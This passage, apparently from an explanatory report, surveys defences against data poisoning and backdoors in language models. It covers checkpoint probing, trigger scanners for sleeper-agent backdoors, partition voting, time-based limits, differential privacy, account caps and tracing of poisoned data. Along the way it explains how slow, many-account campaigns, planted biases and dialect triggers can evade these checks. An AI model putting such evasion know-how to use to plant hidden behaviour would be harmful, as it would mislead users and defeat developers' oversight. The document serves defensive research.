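Two clean models trained with different random seeds could easily differ by more than any of these amounts, so the score would be a poor alarm even with a favorable exponent.

Halder and colleagues attribute the odd exponents to rare material. In a simplified model they solved exactly, some directions in the weights receive so few clean examples that one poisoned example can dominate them. For one setting of that model, the exponent is 1 when every direction has plenty of clean data and 0.5 when some directions don't. This fits the suspicion that subjects with little honest text are the easiest to poison.

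However, the solvable model is a form of linear regression, and extending it to language models relies on assumptions that the team says nobody has fully tested. The experiments also used more poison than most backdoor studies, and the same law may not hold at very low poisoning rates. The experiments measured the damage to clean predictions but not whether the trigger worked.

### Asking the same questions at every checkpoint

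A defender who can guess the subject of a campaign can test it directly. During training, developers save copies of the model called *checkpoints*. The defender prepares questions with two competing answers and puts the same questions to each checkpoint. There is no need to wait for the model to write anything, because its probabilities already reveal which answer it favors:

**preference = log P(first answer) − log P(second answer)**

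A positive result means the model favors the first answer. If the model shifts toward the second answer from one checkpoint to the next, something in the training data is causing the shift.

Churina and colleagues used this measure to study *continued pretraining*, in which a developer updates an existing model with new text. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements of 52 facts, such as the name of the fastest animal. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, both written in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. The team varied the share of false statements.

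| Share of training statements that were false | Share of the models' answers that were the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure above 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that only from 90% up. The share of unclear answers changed little as the dose rose, so the planted answers were replacing correct ones, and the models were not simply becoming less certain.

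These percentages are much higher than the poison rates in other studies because the models were trained only on statements about the 52 facts. They are best understood as shares of the text on one subject. The experiment is some evidence that honest text on the same subject protects a model, since poisoned statements had little effect when they made up a tenth of the total.

The team also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones. This doesn't really test the idea that obscure subjects are easier targets, although it seems to contradict it. Every fact in a given run had the same ratio of true to false statements, whereas obscure subjects on the web are vulnerable mainly because few honest people write about them.

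The models' preferences often changed little for a long time, then switched quickly. With only false statements, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but its stated settings of 1,024 tokens a step imply about a million. A developer who tests checkpoints far apart could see no problem at one checkpoint and find the change complete at the next.

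The questions should also be in the language of the suspected campaign. Churina and colleagues poisoned models in English, then asked them about the same facts in Russian. The number of correct answers fell in Russian too, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the planted one. A test in Russian would therefore have revealed a problem without identifying the planted answer.

Among the general tests, scores on HellaSwag, which measures commonsense reasoning, fell sharply, but most results on two tests of truthfulness and harmlessness barely changed. The 7-billion-parameter model improved at formal logic. The abstract says that the false facts entered "without degrading overall performance", which is hard to reconcile with the fall in HellaSwag scores. At these very high doses, a developer who ran HellaSwag would have had a warning, but nothing would have connected it to the 52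 facts.

The team also tried *activation patching*, which copies the activations at one layer of a clean model into the same layer of the poisoned one. This restored up to 56.8% of the corrupted answers. It worked best in the later layers and less well when the model favored the falsehood more strongly. The team hopes that defenders might detect poisoning earlier from changes in those layers than from the model's answers, but patching needs a clean copy of the model.

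### How many questions it takes

A planted preference is usually a matter of degree, so the defender needs enough questions to distinguish it from chance. Suppose the suspect model and a clean one each answer a separate set of independent questions, and both choose the planted side about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the defender needs about this many:

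**questions per model = 3.92 / shift²**

A shift of 10 percentage points counts as 0.10. The 3.92 is (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 2, where 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions.

The table applies this formula to the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in their largest models, which have 1.3 billion parameters. They reported the shifts, and the numbers of questions come from the formula.

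| Poison rate | Shift before instruction tuning | Questions needed | Shift after instruction tuning | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 310 | 2.3 points | 7,400 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 110 | 3.3 points | 3,600 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 110 | 2.6 points | 5,800 |

At the lowest dose, testing the finished chatbot takes about 24 times as many questions as testing the base model (the version before instruction tuning), so the base model is better for an early check. A positive result gives the developer a reason to examine the data before spending more on the model, though it doesn't prove that users are at risk, since later training may remove most of the bias.

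Graf and colleagues trained a separate poisoned model for each of the three pairs of companies and gave each model 20 questions, so a published score averages 60 answers from three models. By the same formula, a 60-question test can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 26 points, and a 20-question test only shifts of at least about 44 points. The individual scores are therefore imprecise, but the results before tuning are convincing because the shift appeared at every size and dose.

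A defender needs fewer questions if both models get the same ones and only those they answer differently are examined. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions, detecting the 2.3-point shift takes about 3,000 questions instead of 7,400. Recording how strongly each model favors an answer could reduce the number further. But 310 rewordings of one question about Citroen and Renault are not independent, so the defender may need more questions than these estimates suggest.

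The larger difficulty is finding an unpoisoned model for comparison. A developer can use last year's model, but the new model may differ from it because public opinion has changed. Training two small models, one with the suspect text and one without, would give a clearer comparison, but the developer has to know which text to leave out. Each of Graf and colleagues' runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter model took roughly nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips, a small expense for a company that trains chatbots.

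A developer who doesn't know which subject to suspect can feasibly test many. With 10,000 subjects, a 5% false-alarm risk for each would produce about 500 false alarms. Limiting the risk to a 5% chance of any false alarm across the whole set means that detecting an 11.2-point shift requires about 1,200 questions per subject instead of 310, or 12 million in total. If each question requires scoring two sentences of 40 tokens, the full test needs about a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 5.9 trillion in the Olmo 3 mix.

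Statistics can control only the false alarms that come from chance. The two models will also differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so when this test raises an alarm, someone still has to find out why the preference changed, as with an alarm from counting comments.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

*Training-data attribution* addresses that question by estimating which training items contributed most to an answer. The ideal method would be to remove one item, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but nobody could afford to do that for billions of items. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. They use the smooth-valley formula, with *g* now standing for the pull of a single training item:

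**effect of an item on an answer ≈ −(answer's sensitivity to the weights) × H⁻¹g**

The sensitivity is how much the answer would change if each weight moved slightly. Because *H* has a row and a column for every weight, a developer can only approximate it for a large model, which makes the estimates noisy.

This noise is a serious problem when the poison consists of thousands of small contributions. Suppose each of 10,000 planted comments raises the score for a water filter by one unit, and the random error in each estimate is about 20 units. No single comment would stand out. But if the defender averages all 10,000 estimates and the errors are independent, the error of the average is only about 0.2 units, so the one-unit effect is clear.

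The defender therefore learns more by adding up the estimates for each website, account or month than by looking at the highest-ranked comments. These numbers are invented, and real errors may not be independent. Comments from honest fans would also rank highly. Even when attribution can identify the text that led the model to favor the filter, it can't show that one person wrote it.

### Scanners for hidden triggers

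Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to trace. Scanners now partly solve this problem for backdoors. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced research toward a practical scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, and the scanner exploits this. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner first gets the suspect model to write text, which may contain memorized poison, and searches that text for recurring phrases. It then tests each phrase as a possible trigger by checking how the phrase affects the model's output and its *attention*, the weight the model gives to each part of the input.

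Attention patterns can help reveal a backdoor because a trigger can distort them. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, and found that attention concentrated heavily on the trigger. Attention looked normal on clean input, so a scanner has to find a plausible trigger before it can detect the distortion.

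When the backdoor always produced the same output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. On a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models.

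AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the method needs the model's weights, so customers who reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it. It also can't repair a model, and the main option after a positive result is to throw the model away.

A model doesn't always reproduce the poisoned data it has memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one text was related to the backdoor. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with another model's could make that text stand out. The text indicated the general subject of the trigger but not the trigger itself, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

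Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors this way, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Both models tested were small, and the backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining on web text. An attacker who trained the model to hide the evidence could push the trigger out of first place in the overall ranking, although it still ranked first in at least one part of every such model. Attackers who only contribute data don't control training, so they would find this kind of concealment much harder.

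A defender may not need to identify the trigger to stop a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's activations to detect when the model was about to switch to its planted behavior. More than 99% of the time, the classifier ranked a case where the model was about to switch above a normal one. This could protect users while the model is running, but the experiments used models that researchers had deliberately backdoored.

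Some triggers have no fixed wording for a scanner to find. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger. They fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary instructions plus a few prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic answers. With about 1% poison, the smaller model became markedly more toxic when users wrote in that dialect, while its answers to standard American English changed comparatively little. A search for recurring phrases could easily miss this, but a tester could detect it by asking the same questions in both dialects.

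A planted bias is even harder for these scanners to detect because it has no trigger. If 10,000 differently worded comments have taught a model to prefer one water filter, there may be no memorized passage to extract. The model would give everyone who asked the same slightly biased answer, so a scanner that compares its behavior with and without a trigger would find no difference.

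## Limiting what any contributor can do

A careful campaign can get past every method of detection described so far. A developer can prepare for this by limiting how much data from any one account, website or period can change the model. The limit applies whether or not anyone notices the campaign, and nobody has to judge which comments are sincere, but it also restrains honest contributors.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

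*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense of this type with a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part using only the item's content, so a new poisoned item affects only one model and its vote.

Suppose 100 models vote and the leading answer beats the runner-up by 70 to 20 (the votes in this and later examples are invented). At worst, each poisoned part takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up, so the margin shrinks by two. After 24 poisoned parts the leader still wins by 46 to 44. After 25 the vote is tied, and a rule fixed beforehand decides the result. The answer can therefore tolerate about this many poisoned parts:

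**tolerated parts = (votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2**

This number is the answer's *certificate*. It is calculated as if a single poisoned item gave the attacker full control of a part's model, so it holds for any method of poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as they require poisoning some training data.

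The defense lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on three image datasets.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned images that at least half the test answers tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
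| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to learn that 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each could still vote well. For the photographs and traffic signs, dividing the data into more parts made the models so weak that they agreed less, and the certificates shrank too.

It may be hard to do much better than partitioning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures, roughly, that the tolerable amount of poison equals the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If that is true, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense. The choice of model still matters. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that with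 robust models, splitting the data into a few parts can give stronger guarantees than splitting it into many, though only against attacks that change labels.

### How a campaign gets around the vote

A slow campaign defeats the simple version because it poisons too many parts. If *m* poisoned items fall at random into 100 parts, they reach about 100 × (1 − 0.99^*m*) of them. The same formula applies to *m* poisoned accounts if the defender keeps each account's data in one part. The table compares several attacks. The vote of 70 to 20 can withstand about 25 poisoned parts.

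| How the defender divides the data | Attack | Parts reached, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By item | 250 documents | 92 |
| By account | 20 accounts | 18 on average, never more than 20 |
| By account | 40 accounts | 33 |
| By account | 500 accounts | 99 |
| By week | Ten weeks | 10 |
| By week | Two years | 100 |

Dividing by account would stop 20 accounts, but not the 40 that praise the water filter. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022; not the Cao behind SybilRank) used this approach in federated learning. It assigned participants to groups by user ID, which nobody can change after registering. With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, it guaranteed 81% accuracy on handwritten digits even if 100 participants were malicious. But the guarantee holds only up to a set number of malicious participants, and the paper notes that one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones.

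The guarantee holds again if the defender first groups linked accounts, for example by shared payment cards, and puts each group in a single part. If the defender links all 500 accounts, they affect only one part. If the defender links 480, the group and the other 20 accounts affect at most 21 parts, which is still safe. If the defender links only 450, the group and the other 50 affect about 40 parts, and the guarantee no longer holds.

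Grouping unrelated accounts by mistake does much less harm here than in a system that bans people. If the defender mistakes a student dormitory for one operator, the students' data all goes into the same part, and a model still learns from it. The defender can therefore act on weaker evidence than a ban would require, though very large groups would make the parts uneven.

In theory, using more parts also helps. With 1,000 parts and a vote of 700 to 200, the answer would stay the same despite 250 poisoned documents, whichever parts they fell in. But splitting the Olmo 3 mix that way would give each model only 5.9 billion tokens. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model of about 300 million parameters, far smaller than any leading chatbot.

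The certificate probably understates the protection against backdoors. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 100 parts, each part gets two or three, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to plant their backdoor. If that threshold applies to every part's model, the operator would need between 10,000 and 25,000 documents in total. Splitting the data may protect less against a planted bias. If the bias depends on the poisoned share of the text about a subject, that share stays about the same in every part, so the models could all learn the same preference and vote for it.

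### Voting on text

A chatbot's answer is harder to certify than an image label because changing one word can change everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) had all the models vote on each token, then continue from the winning token.

They first tried this on a narrow task, choosing the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. The system picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

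However, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed, but the developer would still have to pay to run 500 models for each answer. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

Open-ended text was much harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's preference dataset into 20 parts and trained models with DPO. With the ordinary vote, they could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer, on average, against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine.

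They had more success with a weaker guarantee, that poison cannot make the model continue with a particular harmful text. This held for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example, and for eight or nine tokens against nine poisoned examples. In the water filter example, the defender could try to certify that a few dishonest raters can't make the model name that brand, but would have to suspect the brand first.

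As with backdoors in pretraining, the vote worked better in practice than the certificates guaranteed. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with attacks on subjects such as Tesla and immigration, the attacks succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% of the time against the 20 voting models. This is encouraging for defending against planted content, because 10% is far more poison than any certificate could cover. But every copy starts from the same pretrained model, so neither the vote nor the certificates protect against poison from pretraining.

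### Limits based on time

An operator can post as much as he likes, but he can't backdate his posts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) builds a defense on this fact. Wang and Feizi measure an attack by its *earliness*, the time from the first poisoned item to the end of data collection, and its *duration*, the time from the first poisoned item to the last. If a campaign runs from January to March and the developer collects data until December, its earliness is twelve months and its duration is three.

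The developer trains a new model every month on recent data and has the latest models vote. Suppose there are 24 models, each trained on one month of data, and a campaign began eight months ago. The 16 older models can't contain any of its poison. If 13 of them vote for one answer and 2 for the runner-up, the first answer still wins 13 to 10 when all eight recent models vote for the runner-up. The result would hold even if the campaign's operator had written everything published in those eight months.

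Duration is harder to certify because the attack could have come at any time in the two years, so the answer has to stay the same whichever run of consecutive months is removed. If each model trains on several months of data, the same attack also affects more models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The models, trained only on headlines from earlier months, predicted which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. When 24 monthly models voted, a sizable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Voting was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which was right 54% of the time on this difficult task.

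A two-year campaign would reach all 24 monthly models, so there would be no guarantee. Withstanding it would take more than 48 models, and the older half would have to agree almost unanimously. Whether old data is useful depends on the subject. When Wang and Feizi trained a model on the latest twelve months of data instead of only the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%.

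A developer can also use dates without voting, by waiting before training on new material. Wang and Feizi suggest that prolonging an attack gives detection methods more data. If an attack added ten or 15 posts a week, the cumulative sum test in the earlier example would normally detect it within a 26-week delay, before any planted post reached a model. The test would rarely detect five extra posts a week in time.

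A six-month delay matters little for web text collected over many years, and a chatbot can look up recent events with a search. But the same delay would defeat the purpose of updating Cursor's coding model rapidly.

### Caps and earned trust

The simplest limit is a cap on how many items each account can contribute to training. A cap of five would still let forty accounts supply the 200 votes in Hillel and colleagues' attack, but under a cap of one the operator would need 200 accounts. A cap doesn't stop a campaign already spread thinly across accounts, but the operator can expand it only by getting more accounts.

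Setting the cap is awkward because a few people usually contribute most of the data. Ganesh and Charles (2025) found in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that the median number of examples per user worked well as the cap for one of their training methods. Suppose nine users contribute 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 50 and 126 examples. The median is 3, so the developer keeps at most 3 examples from each user, or 21 of the 200.

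Some items, such as discussion threads, have several authors. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) presents a method for selecting items from a very large collection so that no user is linked to more than a set number of the selected items. Developers rarely know who wrote web text, so they can usually cap only the amount taken from each website. A cap of 100 articles per domain would still let the Pravda network's 182 domains supply 18,200 articles, unless the developer treated them as one source.

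*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that a cap introduces bias by cutting off the most unusual data, which may also be the most interesting. If a handful of volunteers write most of the text in a small language, a cap on each writer removes most of that language from the training data. To enforce the cap, the company must also keep identity records it could otherwise delete.

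A company can give more weight to accounts that have earned trust. Suppose a vote from a new account counts for a tenth of a normal vote. Five false votes from new accounts would then change a result of 12 to 8 into 12 to 8.5, instead of reversing it to 12 to 13. But someone planning a two-year campaign can let his accounts age or buy old ones, and honest newcomers have little influence at first.

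A developer can also decide how much to trust contributors by how well they agree with data it has checked. In Cao and colleagues' FLTrust system, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and judges participants' updates against it. An account's age doesn't affect the result, but the clean data has to cover the subject under attack. The method also favors contributors who agree with the developer's own selection of data, and it offers no guarantee.

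### Limits built into training

*Differential privacy* limits influence during training itself. The training program restricts how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise, so the model would probably come out much the same without any one example. A number called ε (epsilon) measures the protection, and smaller values are stronger. Its purpose is to keep personal data from leaking, but Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that it also limits poisoning. For the strictest form of differential privacy, their result implies that with *k* poisoned items:

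**chance of a bad result ≤ e^(*k*ε) × chance with clean data**

The exponent makes this protection weaken quickly as poisoned items accumulate. Suppose a clean model has a one-in-a-million chance of preferring the water filter. With an ε of 0.1, ten poisoned items can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, but a hundred can raise it to up to 2%, and with 139 or more the formula sets no limit. With an ε of 2, the limit disappears at seven items. Attacks in Ma and colleagues' experiments achieved less than the theory allows, so the real protection may be better.

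*User-level* differential privacy applies the same limit to everything one user contributes, so *k* counts accounts instead of items. Ganesh and Charles cap each user's examples, then either add more noise than usual or build each training batch from randomly chosen users instead of randomly chosen examples. Choosing users worked better in most cases. They tested both methods by fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on news articles and programming forum posts, and both usefully improved it. They didn't train a whole model this way because the computing might be unaffordable. An operator with 500 accounts would still have far more than the formula can limit.

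Google has pretrained a one-billion-parameter model with a weaker form of the guarantee. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover an author's or website's contributions as a whole, and it treats repeated sequences as separate, so it puts almost no limit on the combined effect of thousands of planted comments.

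Even this protection made the model less useful. The team says VaultGemma is about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. It scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Gemma model without the protection. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma also stated a larger share of inaccurate facts than every ordinary Gemma model it was compared with. A developer who used this method to keep out planted falsehoods could end up with a model that produces more falsehoods of its own.

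### A trusted core

A developer can keep a core of carefully checked data and rely on it most where small amounts of data have the greatest effect, such as the last stages of training. Fendley and colleagues report that further training on clean data has worked well against some poisoning attacks, but that attackers can design other attacks to survive it. Checking enough text to cover every product would also be very expensive.

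Trusted data can also reduce the accuracy lost to partitioning, because every part can share it. Levine and Feizi tried this against attackers who could change only the labels on images. Each model learned from all the images, but only from its own part's labels. With 250 parts, accuracy on the small photographs was 90% instead of 56%, and at least half the answers tolerated 124 changed labels. A chatbot company could similarly start from a model it trusts and partition only the users' votes, though this would be weaker because users also influence the text they vote on.

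### What large developers could afford

A limit that stops 20 dishonest accounts from changing an answer also stops 20 honest people who know something that everyone else has missed. With partitioning, for example, if only 20 people have rated a product and their ratings are spread over 100 parts, at least 80 of the models are trained without any rating of it. Those models could still produce a large majority vote based only on data about similar products.

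The next table gives rough judgments of the costs for a company that trains large language models.

| Limit | Accuracy | Freshness | Computing | Minority voices | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning all pretraining data | Large loss | None | Many models to train and run | Large loss | No |
| Partitioning fine-tuning data | Depends on the task | None | Many copies per answer | Large loss | For small models and narrow tasks |
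| Voting by monthly models | Depends on the subject | Some loss | Several models per answer | Some loss | For small models |
| Cap per account | Small loss | None | Little | Loses prolific contributors | Yes for votes, rarely for web text |
| Weighting by trust | Small loss | Some loss | Little | Loses newcomers and dissenters | Yes |
| User-level differential privacy | Large loss | None | High | Large loss | In fine-tuning only |
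| Delayed use | None on older subjects | Loses the length of the delay | Little | Little | Yes, except for rapid updates |
| Trusted core | Can improve | Some loss | Some extra training | Depends on who selects the data | Yes, as a supplement |

Partitioning may be more practical for reward models, because users don't have to wait for them. A company could train 20 reward models on votes from separate groups of accounts and use the median of their scores when training the assistant. If an operator's accounts all fell into a few groups, the median would limit how far they could move any score. The company would have to run all 20 reward models during training, but only one assistant afterwards. But the certificate would cover only the scores, and small changes in them can still add up over the assistant's training.

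## Whether a warning can come in time

Limits on contributors reduce the damage from an unnoticed campaign, but a defender who notices one still has to act before the poison reaches users. The time available depends on how often the developer updates the model. The cumulative sum test takes seven weeks to detect a campaign that adds 15 posts a week. That is soon enough for a developer who collects web text for years and trains on it once, but one who updates a model every five hours would release more than 230 versions in that time.

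### Five deadlines

A planted web comment gets harder to undo at each of five points: when the operator posts it, when a crawler copies it, when the developer freezes the corpus (fixes its final contents), when training begins, and when the model is released.

| When the alarm comes | What the defender can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the comment appears | Hold it for review | A delay for honest commenters |
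| After posting, before a crawl | Delete it from the page | A moderator's time |
| After a crawl, before the corpus is frozen | Filter out the suspect pages | Honest text on the same pages |
| During training | Restart on a cleaned corpus, or continue without the remaining poison | Part of the training run |
| After release | Restore an older model or train a new one | Up to a full training run, plus the answers users have already received |

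Deleting a comment from a blog doesn't remove it from an archive that has already copied the page, but deleting it may still help if the crawler copies the page again. When the Olmo team found near-identical documents, it kept the latest copy, so a cleaned page could replace the poisoned one.

Shuffling spreads the poison through the whole training run, so once training starts, the developer can't simply return to a checkpoint from before the poison. Suppose the corpus contains 10,000 planted comments and the developer detects the campaign halfway through the run. The model has already trained on about 5,000 of them. Returning to the checkpoint at 10% would waste 40% of the run and still leave the effect of about 1,000 comments. Removing the other 5,000 and continuing would take less compute, but the developer would have to hope that clean text weakens the effect of those already used.

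After release, how hard it is to fix a poisoned model depends partly on who has the weights. A company can replace a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

Votes on a chatbot's answers have similar deadlines, but those deadlines can all fall within one day if the company trains continuously and uses new votes right away.

### Who can see what

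No single organization sees a whole web poisoning campaign. Graf and colleagues divide an attack into injection, when the attacker places the poison on a page, and survival, when the poison gets through crawling and filtering. Site owners control whether strangers can post, crawl operators and developers control what gets copied, and developers control the filtering. Each group mostly has evidence only about the steps it controls.

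| Who | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Blog or comment platform | Accounts, connections and posting times | Whether anyone trains on the page |
| Crawl operator | How a page changed between visits | Which account changed it |
| Dataset builder | The same claim on many websites | Accounts, and often exact dates |
| Developer using web text | What the model has learned | Who wrote the text |
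| Developer using its own users' votes | Accounts, votes, dates and the model | Who is really behind each account |

Suppose forty accounts praise a water filter on forty blogs. A comment platform might notice that the accounts share a connection, but it would probably treat them as ordinary spam and have no reason to tell an AI company. The AI company might notice that its model has started to favor the filter, but it has no account records to show why. The platform and the AI company would have to share user data to link the accounts to the change in the model.

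A company that collects votes on its own chatbot can make the connection alone. It can look for coordinated accounts, train a small reward model with and without their votes, and see whether the water filter's score changes. If it does, the company can remove only those votes. Researchers have traced poison to contributors in federated learning, where the server knows which participant sent each update. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this after an attack has succeeded.

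This makes feedback campaigns easier to catch than web campaigns, but the company loses most of that advantage if it removes user IDs before anyone searches for coordination. A feedback campaign can also be much smaller. Hillel and colleagues planted a false claim with 200 votes, while the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' largest model took the equivalent of about 10,000 comments. The company may therefore have less evidence of a feedback campaign, even though that evidence is better, and less time to use it.

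### When almost everyone is honest

Even good evidence can point mostly to innocent people. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 500 belong to an operator, and a test flags 90% of malicious accounts and 1% of honest ones. It flags 450 of the operator's accounts and 9,995 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts are malicious. (The figures in this example are invented.)

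The platform can require two signals, such as a shared payment card and matching posting times, before it flags an account. If each signal has the same accuracy and their errors are independent, the platform flags 405 malicious accounts and only about 100 honest ones.

But mistakes often have a common cause. Students who live together may share an internet connection, and they may also post at the same times because they have the same timetable. The next table shows how much a common cause matters.

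| Rule | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Two signals with independent mistakes | 405 | 100 | 80% |
| Two signals, 10% of honest accounts flagged by one also flagged by the other | 405 | 1,000 | 29% |
| Two signals, 50% also flagged by the other | 405 | 5,000 | 7% |

A defender can check for this overlap on accounts known to be honest. If the two signals flag the same accounts far more often than expected by chance, the second signal adds little to the first.

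Judging accounts in groups can work better still. Suppose the platform sorts its accounts into 20,000 groups of 50, based on what they praise, and the operator's accounts fill ten of the groups. The platform flags any group in which at least ten members trigger the one-signal test. If honest accounts trigger it independently, a given honest group has less than a one in a billion chance of reaching ten. The operator's groups would average 45 members who trigger it, so the platform would almost certainly catch them.

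This also fails when the mistakes are linked. If the 1% of honest accounts that trigger the test all belong to 200 student dormitories and offices, and each of these forms a group, the platform flags those 200 innocent groups along with the operator's ten. Fewer than 5% of the flagged groups are then malicious, which is hardly better than judging accounts one at a time.

The accuracy a defender needs depends on what they do about flagged accounts. Banning 10,000 honest people to catch 450 fake accounts would be unacceptable. If everyone votes equally often, leaving the flagged accounts' votes out of training would remove 90% of the false votes and only about 1% of the honest ones.

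### Quarantine and tracing

The safest first response is therefore *quarantine*, in which the developer holds suspect items out of the next training run while someone investigates. If the alarm was false, the developer can put the items back. The operator also learns less from quarantine than from a ban, because his accounts keep working.

If the poison has already changed a model, the developer has to find the items responsible. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, showed how to do this for image and malware classifiers, starting from one mistake that the poison caused. Their method divides the training data into two clusters according to how each item affects the weights. It then adjusts the model to forget one cluster and repeats the input that caused the mistake. The cluster is innocent if:

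**loss on the mistake with all the data ≥ loss on the mistake without the cluster**

Here a low loss means that the model gives the wrong answer a high probability. Forgetting clean data leaves the poison with relatively more influence, so the wrong answer is at least as likely as before. Forgetting the poison makes the wrong answer unlikely. In one test, the loss was 0.09 at first (a probability of roughly 91% for the wrong answer), 0.02 after the model forgot a clean cluster (98%) and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one (0.1%). The method discards the clean cluster, divides the remaining data again and repeats until it can discard no more.

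Across six kinds of attack, at least 98.4% of the items the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned items. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Influence functions, which score items one at a time, got less than 69% on both measures with a small image dataset, and with a large one they had not finished after 15 days on four processors. Shan and colleagues attribute this weaker performance to poisoned items working as a group, with each contributing too little to measure reliably.

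That is encouraging for detecting a campaign made of many small contributions, but the team's image backdoors poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than a slow campaign would. The method also needs a clear mistake to start from. The chatbot's recommendation of this filter isn't necessarily a mistake, and a model with a planted bias may answer a given question the same way a clean one would. A defender might replace the single mistake with an average over a thousand questions, but the team didn't test this.

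Shan and colleagues also warn of *false flags*, in which an attacker designs a mistake so that tracing leads to an innocent data supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Even a correct result identifies only data, so the developer still needs reliable records of where each item came from.

### Tracing poison in language models

Newer methods trace a language model's unwanted behavior to its training data. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) start with a user's report that a coding model has written unsafe code. A language model describes the flaw, a search finds similar code in the training files, and the language model checks which of those files contain the same flaw. For most of the attacks they tested, they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, a much lower share than in the earlier study. They report high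 accuracy and few false identifications.

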